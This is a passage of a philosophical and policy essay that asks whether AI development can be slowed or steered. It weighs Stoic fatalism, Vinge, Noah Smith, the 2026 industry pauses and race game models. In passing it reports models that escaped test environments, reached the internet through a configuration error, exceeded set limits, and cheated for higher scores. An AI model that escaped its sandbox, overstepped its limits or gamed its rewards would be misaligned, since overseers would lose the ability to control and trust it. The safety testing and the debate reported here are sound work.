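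Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, found the mistake in the words "whether or not". He accepted that some facts are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, we can't add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because he must do so to have a son. Similarly, Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. The translation calls such events "condestinate", meaning fated together. A patient may be fated both to recover and to call the doctor who cures her.

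The first premise is therefore false for anyone who will recover because of a doctor. "You will recover" describes what will happen, so it doesn't imply that you would recover even without a doctor.

Chrysippus allowed for simple facts, so his reply doesn't show that every outcome depends on what people do. Each case therefore has to be checked. A singularity does depend on what people do, at least for now, because people have to design chips, pay for data centres and train models. It could become a simple fact only once machines can do all this without people and nobody can stop them.

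One person's action may make no difference. An engineer who resigns from an AI company may be replaced within a month, even though all the engineers together could halt the work. People can easily go from "there is nothing I can do" to "there is nothing anyone can do", but only the second claim is fatalism about the outcome.

### Fatalism, determinism and confidence

Chrysippus was a determinist, meaning he thought earlier causes settle everything that happens. He still rejected the idle argument, because people's decisions are among those causes. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius recorded his illustration in *Noctes Atticae*. Someone who pushes a cylindrical stone down a slope starts it moving, but it keeps rolling because of its shape. In the same way, outside events act on people, but what they then do depends on their character.

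This did not satisfy everyone. According to Cicero, the philosopher Carneades argued that if earlier causes settle everything, nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded that they don't settle everything. Philosophers still argue about it. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) finds many of Alexander's ancient objections to the Stoics unconvincing but defends his version of the idle argument. The title of *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) refers to the same argument.

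A government considering rules for AI needs to know whether the rules would change what happens, and a determinist can study that as well as anyone. The government doesn't first have to decide whether anything can be in our power if earlier causes settle everything. Carneades and Chrysippus disagreed about that, though both thought that some things are in our power.

Confidence is a separate matter again. Suppose a patient has a 97% chance of recovering with a doctor and a 30% chance without one, and her friend is 97% sure that she will call the doctor. The friend should then be about 95% confident that she will recover:

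0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.30 ≈ 0.95

Yet the doctor improves her chances by 67 percentage points. The friend is confident largely because he expects her to act.

To find out whether a claim is fatalist, compare two probabilities:

effect of an action = chance of the outcome if people take it − chance if they don't

A fatalist says that nothing people could do would change the chance of an outcome. That chance can be high or low. For example, someone could be a fatalist about a comet with a 1% chance of hitting Earth next week, because it would be too late for anyone to deflect it.

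Several people who made alarming statements in late 2026 were not fatalists by this test. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies, but he hopes to do better than a coin flip and wants to start slowing down now.

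In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the chance that a system able to fully automate AI research will appear in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He added that the date would be later if companies or governments act together to limit progress, so his forecast includes a guess about what people will choose. In another post, *AI #194*, he asked readers not to treat such predictions as "assurances" and to be prepared for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal.

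Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further and said that the singularity had begun. But his speech at an IMF meeting that October, published in *Import AI 477* (2026), focused on how humanity could share the benefits if it showed enough foresight and restraint. That advice would make no sense if he thought the outcome was fixed.

### Vinge's premise about competition

Unlike the idle argument, Vinge's 1993 claim that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will" rests on a reason about what people will do, although it sounds fatalist. Vinge thought that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first. On this view, laws can change who builds a superhuman machine but cannot prevent it from being built.

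Vinge uses the same premise later in his paper to answer the suggestion that rules built into such a machine could keep it safe. He argues that rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

There is evidence for the pressure he described. According to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds at which their models would call for caution, then moved those thresholds as competition increased. In *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?*, the physicist Oh Se-jung, a former president of Seoul National University, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma in which each developer would accept limits if the others kept to them but fears that a rival will cheat.

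The dilemma depends on how much a company gains by racing alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company then does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1. Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous even for the winner, so that it gets only 2. A company that expects its rival to slow down should do so too, because it would get 3 points instead of 2, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race. In this second game, the companies mainly need a way to check on each other.

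Vinge thought that even governments in deadly fear would keep advancing AI. But such fear is a good reason to think they would be playing the second game, in which restraint can hold. His best reply is that nobody knows which advance would be fatal. Every earlier step brings a real advantage, and a government may take the last step believing it is like the others. This is plausible, and it supports his prediction much better than merely citing "competition" does.

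Binding rules can also change the first game. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* argues that safety stops being a disadvantage if every leading developer has to obey the same rules. Vinge would say that no rule binds everyone. Whether he is right depends on how many organisations can build such systems and whether anyone can monitor them. Oh thinks AI systems are harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, because private companies do most of the work and data centres are much smaller than uranium enrichment plants.

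Vinge argued that the singularity can't be prevented, but he still thought people should act. He wrote that "we are the initiators" and compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off. He thought people could choose the initial conditions, though he admitted that the right nudge may be hard to identify. He recommended more work on amplifying human intelligence, including projects as modest as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

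### Noah Smith's case against slowing down

The economist Noah Smith took up Vinge's sentence in an essay of 20 November 2026, when many people in the industry wanted to "pace the frontier", or deliberately slow the development of the most advanced AI. He wrote that "if an intelligence explosion is possible, it’s going to happen", and that there is "probably just not much we can do" about how it turns out. Vinge agreed that an explosion would happen if it was possible, but he rejected the claim that people probably can't do much about the outcome.

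Smith is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen, and argues about what would follow if one were possible. He says everyone agrees that AI is improving steadily and rapidly, so if an explosion begins at some level of ability, AI will reach that level. Halving the pace would move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and here he quotes Vinge on competition. Smith is slightly more hopeful than Vinge because he thinks people who were frightened enough could slow AI down, though he doesn't believe they could stop it.

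The usual reason for slowing AI development is to give alignment research time to catch up. This research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Smith grants that a slowdown might work if progress stays steady. In an intelligence explosion, he thinks, human researchers would fall behind immediately, and the superintelligent AI would work out alignment for itself.

| Step | Logical or empirical | What it depends on |
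|---|---|---|
| If a threshold exists, AI will reach it | Empirical, though it sounds logical | Progress neither levels off below the threshold nor stops |
| Halving the pace doubles the wait | Arithmetic | The slowdown starts now and the threshold stays where it is |
| Only a complete halt prevents the explosion | Logical, given the first step | Slowed progress never runs out |
| A complete halt is unattainable | Empirical | Politics, and Vinge's premise about competition |
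| Alignment research cannot keep up | Empirical | How fast the explosion is, and whether earlier work still helps |
| So people can hardly affect the result | An inference from the rest | A delay changes nothing important except the date |

Steady progress today is not enough to establish the first step. Suppose a capabilities index rises by 14 points this year, roughly the recent trend, and each later year's rise is half the previous year's. The total rise will never exceed 28 points. If the explosion starts 30 points above today's level, it is possible in the sense that a better system would set it off, but it never happens. Smith can fairly reply that the present data show no such slowdown, which makes the first step an ordinary forecast.

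Smith's dates are correct if the pace halves. An explosion five years away at the present pace would be ten years away at half the pace, twenty at a quarter and fifty at a tenth. He is strictly right that any pace above zero gets there eventually. But slowing to a tenth, even without a halt, would add 45 years, which is much more than "a few extra years". His argument depends on an unstated estimate that people could do little better than halve the pace.

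A good reason for that estimate, which also strengthens his case, is that a slowdown has to hold back more and more people over time as better algorithms make a given system cheaper to train. If efficiency triples every year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years, which thousands of organisations could afford. If the slowdown also covers research, and efficiency improves at half the pace, the run will cost about $64 million, which is still within reach of far more groups than can pay $1 billion now.

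Smith supports his claim that a halt is impossible with Vinge's argument and his own judgement. That judgement is reasonable, since the training pauses at some companies in 2026 fell well short of a lasting worldwide stop, but it doesn't prove that a halt is impossible. Christiano also gives a reason to doubt that slowing and stopping are separate options. He wants to slow down now so that people can build the security, governance and risk management they would need to brake hard later. If he is right, a delay makes a halt more attainable.

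Most of the disagreement is about alignment. Smith is surely right that people can't supervise research that moves a thousand times faster than they do. But he also says that the AI itself would then decide on its alignment, and what it decides would depend on what it wants at the start, which human researchers can influence beforehand. Suppose the explosion runs through fifty generations of machines, and each has a 1% chance of losing the aims it inherited. The chance of losing them at some point is about 39%. If better research before the explosion cuts the risk to 0.1% per generation, the total falls to about 5%, so two years of such research could be very valuable.

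Smith can answer that nobody knows how to give the first generation the right aims, so there is nothing to pass on. Christiano's lectures give this some support. He reports that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and sometimes cheat to get them, that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that no available fix is reliable. If two more years of research would bring no better method, the delay would add little safety, so Smith most needs to settle whether they would.

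### What a delay could change

Smith jokes that people could spend the extra years with their loved ones and try some new restaurants. For anyone who expects a catastrophe, those years are worth more than he suggests, because five more years for eight billion people is forty billion years of human life.

A delay could also change who builds the first such system, how many rivals they have, and what laws apply to them. Five years is long enough for at least one American presidential election and many treaties. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) examine which problems people can leave for a well-aligned superintelligence to solve. Some problems arise before it could help, and others must be addressed before then because the opportunity will be gone. Their list of challenges includes AI takeover, new weapons, concentrated power, and locked-in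 values. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is certain still has reason to work on these.

A delay could also make some things worse. If companies kept building data centres while research slowed, an intelligence explosion would begin with far more chips available and might go faster. A delay could also let a less careful developer catch up with a careful one. These are reasons to design a slowdown well, or perhaps to oppose a particular one. They also count against the idea that timing doesn't matter, because a delay couldn't make things worse unless the date made a difference.

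Smith accepts that slowing down might help if progress stays steady, and he doesn't know whether it will. So even if every step of his argument is right, a slowdown could still be worthwhile in case there is no intelligence explosion.

He also argues that AI can change dramatically without an intelligence explosion. In three years, he writes, AI went from failing to add numbers reliably to solving problems that had defeated all human mathematicians, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he predicted that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" with or without one. He also points out that firms tend to adopt a technology quickly once it is useful enough, as happened with electricity, so steady progress can bring sudden change. This argument does not depend on fate, and a reader who accepts it should worry less about explosions and more about the progress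 already under way, rather than give up.

### Pessimists, accelerationists and sceptics

The pessimist's version of the argument is "we are doomed, so there is nothing to do". Geoffrey Hinton came close to it in 2023 when he told an interviewer "My intuition is, we're toast", as the historian Timothy Garton Ash recalls in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026). Hinton has also put the chance of human extinction at 50%, because he has no idea how to estimate the real number. But he doesn't behave like a fatalist. In November 2026 Common Dreams reported his warning that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, which only makes sense if acting could help. Garton Ash puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90%, but he too wants people to think hard and fast about it.

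A high chance of doom doesn't by itself make effort less valuable. A policy that cuts the risk from 90% to 89% saves as many expected lives as one that cuts it from 10% to 9%. To conclude that effort is pointless, a pessimist must also claim that nothing can reduce the risk. Despair can also make doom more likely, if people who might have acted decide there is no point.

Accelerationists say "it is coming anyway, so we should build it first". This fatalism is selective, because it treats the technology as inevitable but not who will build it first. According to Oh, the Trump administration argues that slowing down would give China a chance to catch up. Some people who dislike the race reason in the same way. The columnist Mohamed Chebaro, in *Man versus machine in the age of AI*, calls the technology industry "too big to fail and too big to slow down" because a slowdown would upset the infrastructure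 boom. That would be expensive, but the expense doesn't make a slowdown impossible.

The "build it first" argument also assumes that the rival would carry on regardless and that being first would help. The race itself weakens the first assumption. If America builds faster because it expects China to, China has more reason to build faster, and each country's prediction about the other comes true. Fisher and Severini warn that belief in a coming transformation creates this kind of pressure to be first. The second assumption fails if nobody can control the machine, since it then hardly matters who built it.

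A more careful argument for continuing to develop AI involves no fatalism. In November 2026 Scott Alexander criticised the view that AI companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him, reports in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Alexander fears that everyone will be worse off if the most careful companies stop alone and the race continues without them. Mowshowitz replies that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason.

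Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a global pause, and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and a 50% chance without one. The overall chance of survival is then 58%. If a careful company stops alone, the chance of a pause might rise to 25% while the chance of surviving without one falls to 40%. The overall chance drops to about 53%, and Alexander is right. If stopping alone instead raised the chance of a pause to 40%, and the chance of surviving without one still fell to 40%, the overall chance would be 60%, and Mowshowitz would be right. Both men think people's choices matter a great deal, but they disagree about the effects.

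The sceptic's version is "it is only hype, so there is nothing to prepare for". In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz describes people who dismiss AI as worthless because it once sent them to a closed shop or recommended the wrong number of pizzas. He is critical of these people, and no serious sceptic argues like that, but the conclusion that there is nothing to prepare for is more common than this reasoning. Like the pessimist's version, it treats a prediction (this time that nothing much will happen) as a reason why no action could matter.

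Doubts about superintelligence don't support fatalism. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rejects estimates of the probability of doom and doubts that AI is about to act on its own motives. It still argues, consistently, that companies and governments must deal with real risks, because criminals and states can do terrible damage with software that has no will of its own. This position is more useful than either "doom" or "hype".

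Mowshowitz predicts that if 2027 ends without superintelligence, some people will make another form of the sceptic's mistake by declaring everyone who thought it possible discredited and dismissing the subject for good. If a believer had given superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving that year and a sceptic had given it 3%, its absence would favour the sceptic by 0.97 to 0.70. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then put about 58% of their trust in the sceptic, which is a real gain but far from a refutation of the believer.

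### When the endpoint is easier to predict than the path

People who predict a definite outcome often can't say how it will come about. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend such a prediction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that we can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go, and that a beginner can be quite sure of losing to a strong chess program without foreseeing its moves. They argue that we can likewise predict, without knowing how it will happen, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods.

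Someone can reasonably predict a catastrophe without knowing exactly how it would happen, so critics who demand an exact story are asking for too much. Vinge made a similar claim in his first article on the singularity, in 1983. Fisher and Severini report that he was more certain that the singularity would arrive than he was about the technical process that would produce it, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important".

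Showing that an outcome is possible doesn't show that it is inevitable. According to Cicero, Carneades held that even Apollo could foretell only events whose causes already made them necessary. Hot water makes the ice cube melt, and people have watched ice melt countless times. The chess game is decided by a gap in skill that can be measured from thousands of earlier games. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to show by argument that nearly all paths lead to the same end. Their two examples illustrate that claim but don't support it. The population formula of 1960 also predicted a definite endpoint without a particular path, and it failed because people began to have fewer children.

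Yudkowsky and Soares are not fatalists about the whole course of events. The first word of their title is "If", and they want governments to stop anyone from building the machine. Two questions separate their position from Vinge's and Smith's:

| Writer | Can people prevent it? | If it happens, can people affect how it goes? |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, on the singularity | No, if it is possible at all | Yes, by choosing the initial conditions |
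| Smith, on an intelligence explosion | No, if it is possible at all | Probably not much |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, on superintelligence | Yes, by not building it | No, with anything like present methods |

The cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman disputes the last answer in the table. In a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he said that "Bad things can happen without it being extinction", and that people would then have a chance to stop. To persuade him, a pessimist would have to show that things will keep getting worse and that nobody will be able to reverse the damage at any point. Shapira replied that he couldn't see anyone at the AI companies with a button that would stop everything. Korman answered that somebody outside the companies could act, if necessary with a drone strike on the data centre.

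Korman is right that people, unlike the molecules in a melting ice cube, can notice what is happening and try to escape it. The chess example supports Yudkowsky and Soares better, because a beginner responds to the stronger program's moves and still loses. But the beginner has agreed to play to the end, whereas people who are losing to a machine might unplug it or bomb it while they still can. So the example works only if the gap in ability becomes large before people realise that they should stop the machine.

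Whether accidents lead governments to stop dangerous AI work depends heavily on speed. Suppose that each serious accident has a 20% chance of making governments stop the work. If there is time for only one accident, the work has an 80% chance of continuing. If there is time for ten, and the chances are independent, it has only about an 11% chance. The chances probably wouldn't be independent, however, because whatever stops governments from acting after the first accident, such as fear of a rival country, is likely to remain after the second. The true figure for ten accidents would then lie somewhere between 11% and 80%.

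## Testing the claim that AI development cannot be slowed or redirected

"Nobody can stop AI" is a claim about what governments, companies and researchers will do, so evidence about their behaviour can support or weaken it. People use it to mean three different things:

- Nobody can halt AI development everywhere and for ever.
- Nobody can delay it.
- Nobody can steer it, which would mean changing what people build, in what order and under what rules.

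The claim that AI development cannot be halted permanently is probably true and almost impossible to refute. It is true if even one developer carries on, in any country or century, and no one can observe that a halt has lasted for ever. It also matters least, because few proposals need such a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, even this bill would pause other advanced AI only until there are federal safety rules.

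To refute the claim that nobody can delay AI, it is enough to find one case where AI arrived later than it otherwise would have. A company that postpones a training run delays AI as a whole only if its rivals don't reach the same capabilities first. Redirection is easier to demonstrate, because it takes only one rule or decision that changed what someone built.

People often argue that AI development can't be halted permanently, then conclude that delaying it is useless. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that this comes from a habit of treating any force above zero as unlimited. Someone with this habit would dismiss a delay because it can't last forever, or a law because it would miss one dangerous project. She admits that this explanation may be unfair.

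### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, disputes the idea that people build every technology that would be profitable. In one of her examples, the US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes many technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many people at the time thought they were inevitable. For instance, states gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

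Lists of technologies that people chose not to pursue can include some that weren't good enough. Maas mentions that electric cars lost out to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine, but weak batteries are a simpler explanation. He also points out that a weapon nobody built leaves few records, so historians probably undercount the times people held back.

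Four cases show how differently restraint can work.

**Human cloning and germline editing.** Scientists announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Nobody has credibly demonstrated cloning a human since then, although no binding worldwide treaty forbids it. Restraint has held less well for germline editing, which changes genes that a person's children will inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace finds this restraint striking because countries arrived at it without explicit coordination, even though the technology might make them more competitive.

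But any competitive advantage from edited children would take decades to appear. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that a company, by contrast, can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, which makes it harder for politicians to support strict rules.

Local protests led to the cancellation of a nuclear power plant at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such decisions cause losses of up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. It also reports that safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Construction did not stop worldwide, since France built many plants in the same period.

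Nuclear power also shows how limits on using a technology can slow its development. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by the same fraction. When countries built fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. AI companies could avoid much of this effect, because they can use a model for their own research without selling it. A law that restricts only the release of models might therefore do little to slow AI development.

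**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that were used in refrigerators and spray cans but damaged the ozone layer. Every UN member eventually joined, and the world has phased out nearly all production of the chemicals the treaty covers. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one CFC. They later traced a large part to eastern China, and the emissions fell again. This treaty was easier to keep than one on AI would be because manufacturers had substitutes and anyone could look for cheating by sampling the air.

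Narrower "tool AI" may be a partial substitute for systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* discusses Anthony Aguirre's proposal to give up such systems and build tool AI instead. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, expects people to lose more benefits this way than Aguirre hopes.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them took effect in 1975 with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed bad meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. The United States had kept its promise for two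 decades while the Soviet Union broke it, and people fear the same would happen with a treaty on AI.

| Technology | Who held back, and for how long | Value compared with AI | Checking compared with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning and germline editing | Nearly all scientists and governments; since 1997 for cloning, with a known violation in 2018 for editing | Much lower, and slow to arrive | Harder, because a small laboratory is enough |
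| Nuclear power | Some countries, for decades | High, but much of the benefit goes to the public as cleaner air | Easier, because a power station is obvious |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Almost everyone, since 1987 | Lower, with substitutes available | Easier, because the air carries the evidence |
| Biological weapons | The United States since 1969; the Soviet Union cheated | Military value but no commercial value | Harder, because the same laboratories can make vaccines |

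None of these technologies combines quick profits with military value as AI does. The record shows that people don't always build whatever is useful, but it is weaker evidence that they could hold back AI. Maas lists several factors that helped states hold back on their own: a long and uncertain wait for any benefit, no profitable use in the meantime, a single institution in charge, and public dislike of the technology. He finds these missing or weaker in AI.

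AI is easier to control than biological weapons in one respect. Carlsmith points out that the most advanced AI needs large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which governments could monitor or restrict. But even if governments know where the chips are, inspectors may find it hard to tell a data centre that is training an AI system from one that is updating a search engine, as AI Impacts notes.

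The standard for success may also be higher for AI than for nuclear power. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so preventing most of them prevents most of the danger. AI Impacts warns that if one powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, rules as effective as those on nuclear power wouldn't be enough. But even rules that eventually fail could delay such a system.

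Restraint can also end quickly. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back research into cooling the planet artificially, which was once close to taboo. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* says the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and that the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years. AI research is already a large field in which many people have built careers, so a taboo on it would be harder to establish.

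### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The same month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers slow down behind a safety car, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

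On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

Eight days later, OpenAI paused again after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, which lasted only 11 days, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training.

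Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long initial stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others, but smaller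 research projects continue.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports. OpenAI had also published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, and it suggested that the industry track the pace of progress with this measure.

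These events refute the claim that an AI company can't slow down while it has rivals. They are much weaker evidence that AI as a whole will arrive later. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. At that rate, a company makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 24 months. If it stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make about 21 months' worth, and Anthropic didn't stop completely.

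Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. The post still accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also points out that new products kept coming out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November. OpenAI released new versions of its models that month, and Mowshowitz's *AI #196* described feedback on Google's new Gemini Neon as remarkably positive.

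In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Nine months later, it delayed a training run even though its rivals were close behind. A company's stated policy is therefore a poor guide to whether it will slow down.

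The US government refused to slow AI down but was willing to steer it somewhat. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. His administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, and on 29 September six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. Siegler mentions a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release.

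Trump's refusal to slow AI development is strong evidence that a national slowdown is unlikely while he is president. It doesn't show that the government couldn't impose one, because refusing was his choice.

### Whether a pause is infeasible or only unwelcome

Amodei opposes a full stop. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) quotes him as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. These are mostly reasons to think a pause undesirable rather than infeasible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be made safe, which assumes that at least one company could stop.

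Carlsmith offers a way to judge whether a delay is desirable. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would mean that 0.75% of the people now alive die when they could have been saved. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as a nuclear war, at about 0.1%. He estimates that a delay is worthwhile if each year of it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

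This estimate assumes that everyone slows down together and can start again when they choose. Carlsmith warns that restraint in practice could concentrate power in the hands of whoever enforces it, or let authoritarian governments catch up.

Whether one country can delay AI development alone also depends on how long the delay needs to be. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if they all stopped together, they could wait roughly that long before losing their lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he considers an agreement with China necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei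 appears to think that slowing down at home would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Amodei proposes a speed limit instead of a pause. He wants American law to require companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next generation. Anthropic is testing its own 14-day wait, during which it can still use a new model for safety and security work.

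In the growth models, such a rule could matter more than its length suggests. Doublings on the hyperbolic curve last 12 months, 6, 3 and so on. If each doubling needs a new model, a three-month wait changes these times to 15 months, 9, 6 and so on, and no doubling can take less than three months. Growth could still be very fast, but the formula would no longer reach infinity at a finite date. The rule would fail if each generation brought a bigger leap than the last, or if companies could disguise capabilities work as safety research. Tech Trenches raises the second objection to Anthropic's 14-day wait, because Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

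Amodei accepts that voluntary steps are not enough. He wants the authorities to be able to block a dangerous model's training or release, and outside evaluators to have almost the same access as employees. AI Impacts gives a reason to think such powers could be effective. The public blames regulators when they approve something harmful but rarely when they block something useful, so regulators tend to be cautious. That caution would help slow AI down, though it could also keep good systems from people who need them.

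### The race argument

The most common argument that nobody can slow AI down is that a rival will build it anyway. Grace models this as a two-player game. A player who builds a powerful AI system loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if either player builds, there is a probability p that the system destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10 units. The table gives a player's average result.

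| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

Grace works through the case where p is 50%. If the rival holds back, a player gets −1 by building and 0 by also holding back. If the rival builds, the player gets −6 by building and −10 by holding back. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does.

The same table gives the best choice for every other value of p. If p is below 45%, a player should build regardless of what the rival does, which is the arms race people usually have in mind. If p is between 45% and 90%, the player should copy the rival. If p is above 90%, the player should never build.

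These thresholds depend on Grace's payoffs, and extinction is surely much worse than losing a race. If each player loses 100 units from destruction instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, while the upper one stays at 90%. Anyone who puts the chance of disaster above 8% then has a reason to hold back if the rival does too. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion using an example in which the risk of extinction is 10% if neither country rushes and 50% if one of them does.

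Restraint can also fail in this game. Suppose one government puts the danger at 50% and the other at 2%. The second will build regardless, and the first should then build too, despite expecting an even chance of disaster. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem. A single powerful country that doesn't believe in the danger can therefore start a race, and evidence that changes its mind may do more good than a treaty it doesn't want.

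A rival's decision to race isn't always a reason to join in. In another of Grace's models, two players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of each player's safety work also protects the other. She gave unaligned AI only a 7% chance of causing doom and assumed that the rival put everything into speed. Even then, the other player's best choice was to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer helped more than improving its own chance of winning. Grace says these models probably aren't very good, and that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. But they do show that "China will build it" isn't enough to settle whether to race.

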